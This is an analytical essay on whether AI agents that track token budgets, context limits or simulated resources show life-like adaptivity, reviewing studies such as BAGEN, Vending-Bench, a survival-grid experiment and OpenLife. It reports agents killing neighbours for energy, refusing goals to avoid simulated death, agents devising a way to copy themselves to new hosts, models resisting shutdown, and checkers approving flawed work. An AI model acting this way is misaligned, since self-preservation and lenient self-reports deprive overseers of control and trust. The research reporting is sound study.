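If an agent has 40,000 tokens left, knowing that is of limited use unless it can estimate whether the rest of the job needs 10,000 or 100,000. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 Instant and Gemini 3.1 Pro, make such estimates. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, searching for information, repairing real software and running a simulated warehouse for 24 weeks.

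They first recorded each model doing the tasks without a budget constraint. They then replayed the recording up to each step, stated how much the model had used so far, and asked the same model for a lower and an upper estimate of what it still needed. The model could also declare the task impossible. For a task that the model had in fact completed, an estimate earned

score = 1 − (upper − lower)/*R*

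if the true remainder *R* lay between the two figures, and 0 if it did not. (The score could not fall below 0.) If a model needed another 1,000 tokens and estimated 800 to 1,100, it scored 0.7. An estimate of 900 to 950 scored nothing because it missed, and so did one of 500 to 1,500, because it was too wide to be useful.

The models were poor at estimating these ranges. Opus 4.7 completed the most software repairs, 71.9 per cent, but only 30.3 per cent of its ranges there contained the true figure. The highest share for any model on any task was 50.2 per cent, by Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the ranges that missed the true figure were more often too low than too high.

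The models were also slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even late warnings could save tokens. Lin and colleagues evaluated a simple rule that ends a run the first time the model declares the task impossible:

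| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms during successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The false alarms lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The model judges whether it can finish, but only because the researchers ask it to, and the rule determines when it stops. The experiment therefore does not show whether the models would have given up on hopeless tasks if nobody had asked them.

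Lin and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the puzzles. Training on examples raised its accuracy in predicting success or failure from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. Its ranges improved less, containing the true figure 10.5 per cent of the time at first and 47 per cent after a further stage of training by reward. Training by reward alone did not work, because the model learned to call everything impossible or to give answers in an invalid format. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their score on the first, so most of what they had learned was specific to that task.

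### Noticing an error and trying again

In the simplest case, the computer detects that a command has failed and returns an error message. The scaffold adds the message to the model's input, and the model determines how to respond and produces another attempt.

A model can also look for errors without being told to. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, reports that Sonnet 4.5 often wrote and ran short tests of its own work. When it edited a web page, for instance, it fetched the page to see whether the change had worked. Cognition found that this testing generally made long jobs more reliable, but the model's repairs could be odd. In one case, two programs were trying to use the same network port, and the model wrote a complicated script to work around the conflict instead of solving it by shutting one program down.

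Errors that produce no message are harder to catch. An engineer at Anthropic found that models asked to judge their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The engineer therefore had one agent build the software and a second agent check it by clicking through it as a user would. If the result falls below a threshold on any criterion, the scaffold sends it back to the builder with a list of faults. For one stage of building a video-game editor, the second agent checked 27 criteria.

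The checker was also too lenient at first. It found real faults, then wrote that they were not serious and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgements were reasonable. So one agent detected the faults and another corrected them, but a person had to adjust what counted as a fault.

The same engineer asked a single agent and the full system, both using Claude Opus 4.5, to make the game editor. The game characters did not respond to the controls in the single agent's version, but the full system's version was playable. The full system cost more than 20 times as much. This was one comparison by the developer of the models, and the full system also included a planning agent, so the checker may not account for all of the improvement. With the later Opus 4.6, the engineer reduced the checking to a single pass at the end and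 found that easier projects no longer needed it.

Liu and colleagues combined error checking with a budget. When their more elaborate search agent proposes an answer, the scaffold has the model compare it with every condition in the question. If all the conditions hold, the model marks the answer as a success. If some remain unverified but the line of inquiry looks promising and the budget allows, it continues. If it finds a contradiction or has too little budget left to continue, it switches to a different line of inquiry. The model might keep checking a doubtful answer with 80 searches left but switch if it had only 5.

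### Making room in the context window

An agent that works for hours will fill even a large context window unless something removes text from it. The crudest method is to drop the oldest text as new text arrives. A scaffold can instead delete only the results of old tool calls, which are often long and which the agent can usually get again.

A third method, compaction, replaces earlier text with a summary. Suppose a coding agent has read 40 files and tried two repairs that failed. The summary might keep the request, the two failures and the next step, and leave out the contents of the files. For recent Claude models, Anthropic's server can do this automatically if a developer turns it on, so the model does not have to detect that space is running out.

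Models can also save information outside the context window by writing notes to a file and reading them later. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) compares this method with compaction and the deletion of tool results, and treats the three as methods that developers can combine. The quality of the notes depends on the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* gives examples from models playing a long *Pokémon* video game. An earlier model recorded facts such as which creature was a caterpillar. At the same point in the game, Opus 4.6 had ten files in folders, including one of lessons from its failures. One lesson was that a particular wall was solid along its whole length, which could save the model from testing it again.

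Cognition reports that Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes without prompting, and wrote more of them as it neared the end of its context window. Cognition considered removing its own memory system and relying on these notes. But the model sometimes restated the task and left out important details, and the agent performed worse when it had only the notes. In some cases it spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

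### Finishing too early

Cognition reports that Sonnet 4.5 also changed how it worked as its context window filled up, summarising its progress and moving more quickly to finish its tasks. This could be useful near the limit, but the model also took shortcuts and left work incomplete when it had plenty of room. Its estimates of how many tokens it had left were precise but consistently too low. Developers have nicknamed this behaviour "context anxiety".

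Cognition's engineers first put a reminder at the start of the prompt and, when that was not enough, added another at the end. They then turned on a version of the model with a million-token window and had the scaffold stop at 200,000 tokens, which worked well. The real limit was unchanged, but the model no longer rushed. Anthropic's server states the size of the available window, so the model had presumably received a much larger figure. If so, its behaviour depended on the stated limit, which the developer could change without changing the real one.

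It is unclear how much of this came from training. The server gave the model a count, but the model took shortcuts and wrote notes without being asked. Based on the model's behaviour, Cognition suspects that Anthropic trained it to store information in files and to account for how much text its tool calls would produce. Cognition does not explain why the model would still underestimate what it had left when it had a count.

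Anthropic also found that Sonnet 4.5 finished work too early. Compaction did not fix this, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. Engineers had to clear the context window completely and start a new agent with a written handover from the old one, which worked but made the system slower and more complicated. Opus 4.5 largely stopped finishing early, so the engineer who built the game editor could go back to compaction alone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this as an example of how assumptions built into scaffolds about what a model cannot do become outdated. The evidence that the problem existed and then largely went away comes from companies describing their own products, and neither company reports how often the model finished early.

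### A business that can go bankrupt

In a simulation, researchers can let an agent run out of a resource and examine what led up to it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order products by email, set prices and ask a second agent to stock the machine. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

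The scaffold limited the model to the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history and gave it tools for saving notes. The agent could check its balance at any time. If the model produced a message without using a tool, the scaffold automatically prompted it to continue.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, while a person who tried the task once for five hours ended with $844. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, and in its worst run Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing.

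Most of these failures did not begin with a shortage of money. Typically, a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods arrived later in the day. The second agent reported an error. The main agent could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours, but it often treated the missing goods as a crisis.

In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, the model misread the rule about unpaid fees and wrote that the business would fail after ten days without sales. It declared the business closed, and when the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. It still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. A Gemini 1.5 Pro agent wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half of its starting money. Both agents could have checked the relevant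 figure or rule, but they acted on a mistaken account of their situation.

In some runs, the scaffold did little to help an agent recover. An o3-mini agent began writing the names of its tools in ordinary sentences instead of using the required format, so no tools ran. The scaffold kept prompting it to use its tools without pointing out the format mistake, and the agent stayed stuck for about 1,300 messages. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared its business a failure, but the scaffold's reminders kept the run going. Hundreds of messages later, the agent noticed on its own that a delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine, so it tried again and made some sales.

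Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the agents broke down because their memory was full. For each model, they compared the average day on which the history reached 30,000 tokens with the average day on which sales stopped. These are some of their results:

| Model | Memory full | Sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Day 51 | Day 102 |
| o3-mini | Day 52 | Day 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Day 33 | Day 35 |
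| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Day 32 | Day 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Day 111 | Day 25 |

Across nine models, the correlation between when an agent's memory filled up and when it failed was only 0.167. Some agents carried on for weeks with a full memory, and others failed long before theirs was full. The length of the history may still have contributed, since GPT-4o mini did worse with 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history than with 10,000. Backlund and Petersson conclude only that length cannot explain the failures by itself.

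Money did matter when Backlund and Petersson made it scarcer. GPT-4o mini sold far fewer items when it started with $100. When the fee was $5 a day, all of its runs ended before day 100, which is about how long $500 would last without any sales. But removing the fee did not increase sales. The agent often got stuck waiting for the next day, and Backlund and Petersson suggest that it lacked the pressure of a regular cost.

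These results come from models that developers have since replaced several times, so they are weak evidence of how often current agents fail in this way. *AutoVend* (2026), a more recent simulation of the same trade, lists several successors to Vending-Bench, including a second version that runs for a simulated year. It also notes that an agent's final balance does little to explain why it succeeded or failed. The detailed records of the older runs are still useful for that reason.

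### Agents that die at zero energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave running out of a resource a more severe consequence. They placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where moving used 2 units of energy, standing still used 1 and reaching a food source added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died, and the program removed it. At each step, the scaffold showed the model its current energy and what was nearby.

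The instructions included the rule about dying and explained that an agent could share energy with others or kill them and take theirs. They did not tell the agents to survive or give them any other goal.

When food was plentiful, GPT-4o mini agents collected it and reproduced. Reproducing used up 150 units, and most agents did it when they had little more than that, which left them with almost no reserve. An agent with 155 units, for example, would have had enough left for two moves. Few agents died, but there was food all around them.

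Masumori and Ikegami then put pairs of agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in half. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials and that GPT-4o attacked in five of them.

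Masumori and Ikegami repeated the trials, this time telling the agent in one added sentence that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed the same. They take GPT-4o's change as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct. But the rules about energy and death were the same in both versions. The change could equally mean that the model was continuing the kind of story the prompt suggested, since people in survival stories behave differently from people playing games.

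In a last experiment, the instructions did give the agents a goal, to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the way was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the agents had to cross poison and the instructions warned that stepping on it would soon kill them, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of trials. GPT-4o agents often stopped at the edge or turned back. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time.

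The agents that refused were responding to a written warning, while they were still far from running out of energy. Masumori and Ikegami think models learn such responses from the human writing in their training data, which often describes people trying to stay alive. This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing models trained on different kinds of text. They also leave open whether the agents had formed a goal of their own or were reproducing a pattern from that writing.

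## Is that tracking a form of adaptivity?

An agent that reads its token count and hurries as it runs low looks something like a bacterium that turns back from a shortage of food. To find out how far the likeness goes, one can turn Di Paolo's definition, and what it takes for granted about living things, into five tests:

1. Is there a limit beyond which the system ceases to exist?
2. Does the system's own activity produce that limit?
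3. Does the system tell approaching the limit from retreating from it?
4. Does it act to reverse an approach?
5. Is its response graded, so that it does more when the danger is greater?

Di Paolo's definition assumes that the system already has a viability boundary, because he was writing about things that produce themselves. The core of the definition is that the system can tell whether it is approaching the boundary or moving away from it, and can reverse an approach. The definition does not mention a graded response. But Di Paolo wanted to explain how some conditions can be better than others for a system that survives them all, and a graded response is good evidence that a system treats some as better than others.

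A machine could regulate well and still have no viability boundary of its own. Candia-Rivera distinguishes the two, treating a system's maintenance of its own identity and its adaptivity as essential, though perhaps not sufficient, conditions for intentional agency.

### Which system is it?

With a language model, it is hard to say which system the tests should apply to. Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish the input text, the operations that transform it, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. For an agent, the main candidates are the weights (the numbers that training adjusted), a single run from the first instruction to the final answer, and the model together with its scaffold and stored notes.

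Suppose a coding agent has filled 190,000 tokens of a 200,000-token context window. Its scaffold replaces the first 185,000 tokens with a 10,000-token summary, which leaves 15,000 in use.

The weights lose nothing, because they stay the same throughout the job. A model that has finished training keeps no trace of the text it processes. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The same weights can also serve many agents at once. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents with their own names and memories, two of which ran on the same Claude model. If the weights were the individual, those two agents would be the same individual.

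After compaction, the run continues from the summary but loses detail, such as the exact contents of the files it had read. Without compaction, the server would eventually reject a request and the run would stop. Unlike a burst bacterium, the stopped run could still be restarted if the scaffold had saved the text. A developer could shorten the text and resume the run the next day, or make two copies and continue both.

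The model with its scaffold loses anything that is in neither the summary nor its notes, but it regains 175,000 tokens of working space. The model and scaffold together are the best candidate for an individual, because what they store affects what they do later. Each OpenLife agent wrote files about who it was and how it should act, and the scaffold gave these files to the model every time the agent woke.

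Masumori and colleagues measured how distinct the six agents became by comparing the content of what they wrote when nobody had messaged them. The differences were close to zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and stayed well above their starting level. In conversation, the agents remained hard to tell apart. The measure reflects what the agents were concerned with, and Masumori and colleagues do not claim it shows a stable personality. But the results suggest that an agent's stored history can create lasting differences between it and other agents. Deleting that history would be a much greater loss than filling a context window, which does not change the stored files.

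Inactivity also affects an agent and a bacterium in opposite ways. A bacterium is precarious, so it has to work to stay away from its limit and falls apart if it stops. An agent moves towards its limit only by working, so if it stops with 10,000 tokens left, it will still have them in a year.

A run ends whether it finishes its job in time or the server cuts it off. The important difference is that the user gets a complete answer when the run finishes. So finishing in time is better by the user's standard, but it does nothing to keep the run in existence.

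### Five systems compared

The table takes the three agents to be models with their scaffolds.

| System | Ceases to exist past a limit? | Produces the limit by its own activity? | Tells approach from retreat? | Acts to reverse an approach? | Graded response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household thermostat | No | No | No, it registers only the present temperature | Yes, but for the room | No |
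| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes, often through proxies | Yes | Yes |
| Agent with a token counter | No | No | Partly, by comparing counts | Partly | Often |
| Agent that retries after errors | No | No | No, it registers failures | It repairs the failure | Not usually |
| Agent that must earn its running costs | Only under its operators' rules | No, or only in small part | Yes, if it follows its budget | It tries to | Yes |

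A simple thermostat does badly on tests of regulation, but an engineer could easily improve its results. A controller that adds more heat the faster the room cools would distinguish movement toward a boundary from movement away from it, and its response would be graded. The cold would still pose no danger to the controller, so passing these tests is weak evidence that anything is at stake for a system.

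An agent with a token counter can estimate how quickly it is using tokens by comparing successive counts. But a fixed budget can only shrink, so the agent never moves away from the limit and has no such movement to distinguish from moving towards it. It can use tokens more slowly or finish early. In a context window, compaction can move the agent away from the limit by freeing space, though the scaffold or server often starts it. The agent's response can also change by degrees as the window fills, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more notes towards the end of its window.

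The agent's activity uses up the space in its context window but does not determine how much there is. When Cognition's engineers gave a model a million-token window and stopped it at 200,000, they chose the effective limit. Part of the limit is a real property of the model, like the point at which a soft robot's skin tears, because the model's accuracy falls as the text gets longer, whatever number the developer chooses. But the agent's activity does not produce the model, so it does not set this part of the limit either.

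Retrying after an error is less like adaptivity than counting tokens is, though it may look more intelligent. The agent retries only after a failure has happened. Ashby's Homeostat had the same weakness, since its switches moved only after a magnet had crossed its limit. A failed command also does not bring the agent closer to ceasing to exist. If anything, repairing the failure brings the agent closer to its limits, because each new attempt uses tokens and money.

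### An agent that has to pay its way

In OpenLife, Masumori and colleagues tried to make an agent's continued existence depend on its actions. The six agents could browse, publish and take payments, and nobody assigned them a task. Each model call reduced an agent's budget, and the researchers counted an empty budget as death.

At first, the scaffold woke the first agent every five minutes, even at night. Each waking cost a few cents, and the agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers solved the problem by lengthening the interval, and only later let the agents change it themselves. The timer therefore caused most of the early spending, and an agent that nobody woke would have kept its money. A bacterium, by contrast, cannot save its reserves by switching itself off completely.

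The agents changed their behaviour as their budgets fell. Mass posting had brought little response, so they turned to writing that only they could produce and looked for platforms that suited them better. This looks like an attempt to move away from a limit, but it did not work. Each agent began with $600, and none earned enough to keep going. From 9 May, the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. About five weeks later, one agent sold a stranger a book of its essays for $5.

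Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents' early design and an internet that gives software few ways to earn money. They also observe that language models can competently solve problems people give them but are markedly worse at finding and solving problems that affect their own survival. A bacterium, by contrast, has to be good at staying alive but can do little else.

Even if the agents had earned enough, an empty budget would not be quite like death, because it does not erase an agent's files and the agent could start again if someone added money. The agents also devised a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to a new host after the others agreed that its old host was dead.

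OpenLife comes slightly closer than the other agents to producing its own limit. If an agent's earnings paid for the model calls that let it earn more, its activity would help to sustain itself. The agent also writes some of the files that shape its next session, which Masumori and colleagues describe as a limited "self-reconstructive loop". But people supply the model, the computers and the rule about empty budgets, and Masumori and colleagues do not claim that the agents are autopoietic.

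Researchers have also reported language models that act to avoid being stopped or replaced. Masumori and colleagues suggest that such models may already have an impulse towards self-maintenance and lack only a place to act on it. But a model might instead resist being stopped because it could not otherwise finish its task, or because it is continuing a familiar kind of story. Even a strong and consistent tendency to avoid shutdown would not show that the model's own activity produced the limit it was avoiding. An engineer could write a short program that copied itself to another computer whenever someone tried to delete it, and few people would think the program had a stake in surviving.

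OpenLife cannot separate these explanations, because its researchers changed how the instructions described the agents. The original instructions told each agent that it was a personal assistant with no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April, the researchers replaced this with a description of the agent as artificial life. The agents then started far more activity on their own. Masumori and colleagues accept that the new description plausibly caused much of the increase.

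### What a false token count would show

Suppose an agent has used 60,000 of its 200,000 tokens, but a faulty counter shows only 15,000 left. The agent writes a hasty summary and stops with most of the job undone. If it had instead used 185,000 and the counter showed 140,000 left, it might start reading a long file and be unable to finish.

Any system that relies on a proxy will make mistakes when the proxy is misleading. *E. coli*, for example, swims towards chemicals that it cannot use. The agent's mistake alone therefore does not distinguish it from the bacterium, or show that it only followed a number and never tracked its own situation.

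An experimenter could still use false counts to find out what an agent is responding to, by changing the signal and the real condition separately, as with bacteria:

| Tokens really left | Tokens reported as left | Agent that follows the counter | Agent that follows the length of its text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140,000 | 140,000 | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| 140,000 | 15,000 | Finishes early | Keeps working |
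| 15,000 | 140,000 | Keeps working and runs out | Finishes in time |
| 15,000 | 15,000 | Finishes in time | Finishes in time |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the two kinds of agent. A real model might fall between the two kinds, because it processes the text itself as well as the counter. An agent that detected a conflict between the counter and its text, and then checked, would depend less on one proxy than a cell with a single receptor does.

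But this would only make the agent better at measuring its distance from the limit, without making the limit its own. The bacterium and the agent differ in how their own mistakes affect them. While a bacterium follows a useless chemical, its reserves keep shrinking whatever its receptors register, and eventually it starves. The agent that stopped too early has produced a poor report. Its user suffers the consequences, and the agent can do the job again with a correct counter.

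A developer could even make the false count true. If the counter shows 15,000 tokens left, the developer can set the scaffold to stop the run after another 15,000. Adjusting the bacterium's receptor can't make a useless chemical nourishing, because whether the chemical is food depends on the rest of the cell's chemistry.

### Why enactive theorists deny that language models are agents

In a paper revised in March 2026, Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions for agency (individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity) to language models. They conclude that the models lack individuality and norms of their own, and are only partly the source of their interactions.

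Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model lacks individuality because its activity does not produce or maintain the model itself. They say it lacks normativity because developers choose the measure of error that training reduces, and because the model does not risk falling apart if it acts badly. They are less strict about interactional asymmetry. They think a model mostly reacts to the text it receives, as a ball rolls down a slope. But because a model's output becomes part of its next input, it can reshape the slope as it goes, and agent software gives it more opportunity to do so. They still deny that this is enough for agency without individuality and normativity.

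They allow that a self-sustaining network of habits could give rise to norms, so their argument doesn't require an agent to have a metabolism. They use themselves as an example. A philosopher who struggles to write a good paper about language models is trying to live up to an identity that has little to do with food or warmth. One therefore cannot dismiss their conclusion as a mere preference for biology.

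One could object that language models now help to make language models. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how DeepSeek used a large model to generate about 800,000 examples of reasoning for training smaller ones. But generating these examples did nothing to maintain the large model. Engineers used its output to make other models, whereas a cell that makes a new enzyme is replacing part of itself.

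Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, focus on precariousness. They find that a language model has no self-producing processes that are at risk and that its behaviour could sustain, so it has nothing to gain or lose by what it writes. They recognise that people can also have something at stake in a conversation or a skilled activity, but a language model does not participate in either in the way their account requires.

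Birhane and McGann's evidence from behaviour is less convincing. On social media, people who want to discuss death write "unalive" because automatic filters may hide posts that contain the word "dead". Birhane and McGann doubt that a model would ever do this spontaneously to keep a conversation going, and add that if models were under any such pressure, they would probably already be steering conversations towards what they "wanted" to talk about. But if a model did begin to behave this way, it could have learned the pattern from people, or its instructions could have encouraged it, as in OpenLife. Its behaviour would count against their prediction without showing that the model had anything to lose. Their argument is stronger if it rests on how language models work.

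Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains more fully why software has so little at stake. The enzymes that read a cell's genes are themselves made by reading those genes, and their folding depends on conditions that the whole cell maintains. A cell therefore has no program that can be separated from the machinery that runs it. By contrast, engineers keep a computer's software separate from its hardware so that one machine can run many programs. This separation also lets a developer pause an agent, copy it or move it to another computer.

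Jaeger concludes that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, while an organism's first goal is to keep producing itself. He accepts that a computer can simulate a self-producing organisation, but argues that current AI systems do not have one and that a simulation would probably leave out something essential.

He also concludes that true general intelligence is extremely unlikely to come from algorithms of this kind. That follows only if general intelligence requires a system to set its own goals, as it does under his definition. A reader can accept his account of how cells and computers differ without expecting computers to fail at any particular task.

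### Which claims depend on older models?

Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence concerns what models could do when others tested them. For example, they write that models never "realize" their mistakes unless prompted, though models can often find them when asked. That was a reasonable description of a chatbot that gave one answer and stopped. But Sonnet 4.5 tested its own work unprompted, and an older Gemini agent worked out on its own why it had been unable to stock its vending machine. Barandiaran and Almendros also say elsewhere in the paper that developers now often build self-evaluation into reasoning models, which is hard to reconcile with "never".

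They could retreat to the claim that models do not correct mistakes for their own sake. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) usefully distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its criteria for success come from the system itself.

Rafiee and Sutton think that language models fail on both counts, because they cannot judge their output without outside signals. That seems too strict a requirement for self-evaluation. When an agent writes a test, runs it and corrects its program, the result comes from outside the model, but a cook who tastes the soup also relies on something outside her head. The objection about criteria is stronger. A program passes the test if it does what the user wanted, and that standard doesn't change as the agent gets better at checking its work.

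Whether models only react depends partly on which system one considers. A model on its own does nothing until text arrives. In OpenLife, a timer woke the agents even when nobody had written to them. Masumori and colleagues counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had posted in the previous 15 minutes, and such messages grew from a small share to a large majority. The agents could also change how often the timer woke them. The model with its scaffold is therefore less reactive than the model alone, as one would expect from Barandiaran and Almendros's account of agent software.

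They also report, citing studies from 2023 to 2025, that language models have trouble with complex plans and score far below people on tests of agents. A better model could prove this wrong without any change in its individuality or norms.

The main objections to calling this tracking adaptivity do not depend on a model's abilities, and would apply even if it caught every one of its own mistakes. Developers would still choose what training rewards, people would still build and repair the computers, and the model's work would still not produce the weights it runs on. To answer these objections, developers would need a different kind of system, in which the agent's activity continually rebuilt the parts that made the activity possible.

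### Does it matter where the limit comes from?

A functionalist would question why a limit has to come from the system's own activity. *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* (Veloz, 2025) describes computational functionalism as the view that mental states depend on their roles, not on what they are made of. Applied to adaptivity, this view suggests that a system that detects an approaching limit and turns back before reaching it is regulating itself, whoever set the limit.

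The functionalist can point out that evolution gave bacteria their receptors, as engineers give an agent its tools. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, similarly think every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer, which may be a programmer or, metaphorically, "mother nature". If getting tools or goals from outside ruled out agency, animals would not be agents either.

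This is a good reply to those who object only that a person chose the machine's goals. It is less effective against the enactive objection, which concerns how the limit is connected to the rest of the system. Biologists who built a cell could not move its limits without changing its chemistry, whereas a developer can double an agent's token budget without changing any part of the agent. Veloz himself does not think that similar behaviour makes organisms and machine-learning systems equivalent, because an organism's goals arise from its need to preserve itself physically.

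Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil avoid the issue by proposing a threshold for agency that does not require life or consciousness. An agent's actions must depend on its history, its surroundings and the actions available to it, and must change all three in turn. The agent must also be able to develop new goals. A capuchin monkey, for instance, starts with the goal of finding food, but once it has learned to open food with a stone, it may try to crack open all sorts of other objects.

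They conclude that current language models fall short because developers prepare them for particular uses, so each is a type of system with too little individual history. They find a simulated town more promising, in which language models controlled characters with their own memories and plans. They think one can argue that the characters are genuine agents inside the simulation, although the characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memories or made up events. By the same reasoning, an OpenLife agent that decides to publish a book because of its earlier failures should be a fairly strong candidate for genuine agency.

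A bacterium does not meet this threshold. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil regard single-celled organisms as self-regulating, but think the cells' responses depend on the kind of organism, not on what each cell has learned. So an artificial agent could meet the threshold even though a bacterium, the standard enactive example of an agent, does not. The threshold does not measure adaptivity, though it may be useful for deciding how far to trust a machine with responsibility, which is one of the authors' concerns.

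In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) stay closer to the enactive conditions but interpret them functionally. They count an artificial system as precarious if the conditions for its continued organisation or capacities can fail, its actions affect whether they fail, and changes in its prospects shape its later behaviour. A simulated body is enough if its state affects what the system can do and carries the consequences forward.

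Chen and Chen built an agent that learned how different ways of speaking affected a partner's willingness to protect it. The agent's choice of words affected how long it could keep going when damage to its simulated body lasted, but not when the experimenters kept resetting the body. Its words influenced the partner in both cases.

The functionalist can exclude thermostats without requiring self-production by requiring that the same individual have something to lose and not get it back at the start of the next round. Chen and Chen therefore do not regard a personal assistant as precarious if it only stores notes between sessions. An agent that can resume after filling its context window should not qualify either, for the same reason. They do accept Masumori and Ikegami's simulated agents, which died when their energy ran out.

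An enactivist will object that those agents lost energy because a program subtracted it. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) make the general point in *A Matter of Time* that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, although the norms governing their persistence have different origins. They argue that if agency only requires an observer to find a state that a system tends to keep, the concept can no longer distinguish norms the system generates from functions someone else gives it.

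López-Díaz and Gershenson, however, allow for degrees of agency. They distinguish between systems that regenerate their own working parts, systems that act to stay viable, and systems that anticipate what may happen and adjust their relation to their surroundings accordingly. An AI agent that foresees a shortage and changes its plans shows some of this anticipation. But in their account of living things, the organisation that anticipates also regenerates itself, and an agent with a token counter can forecast without doing so.
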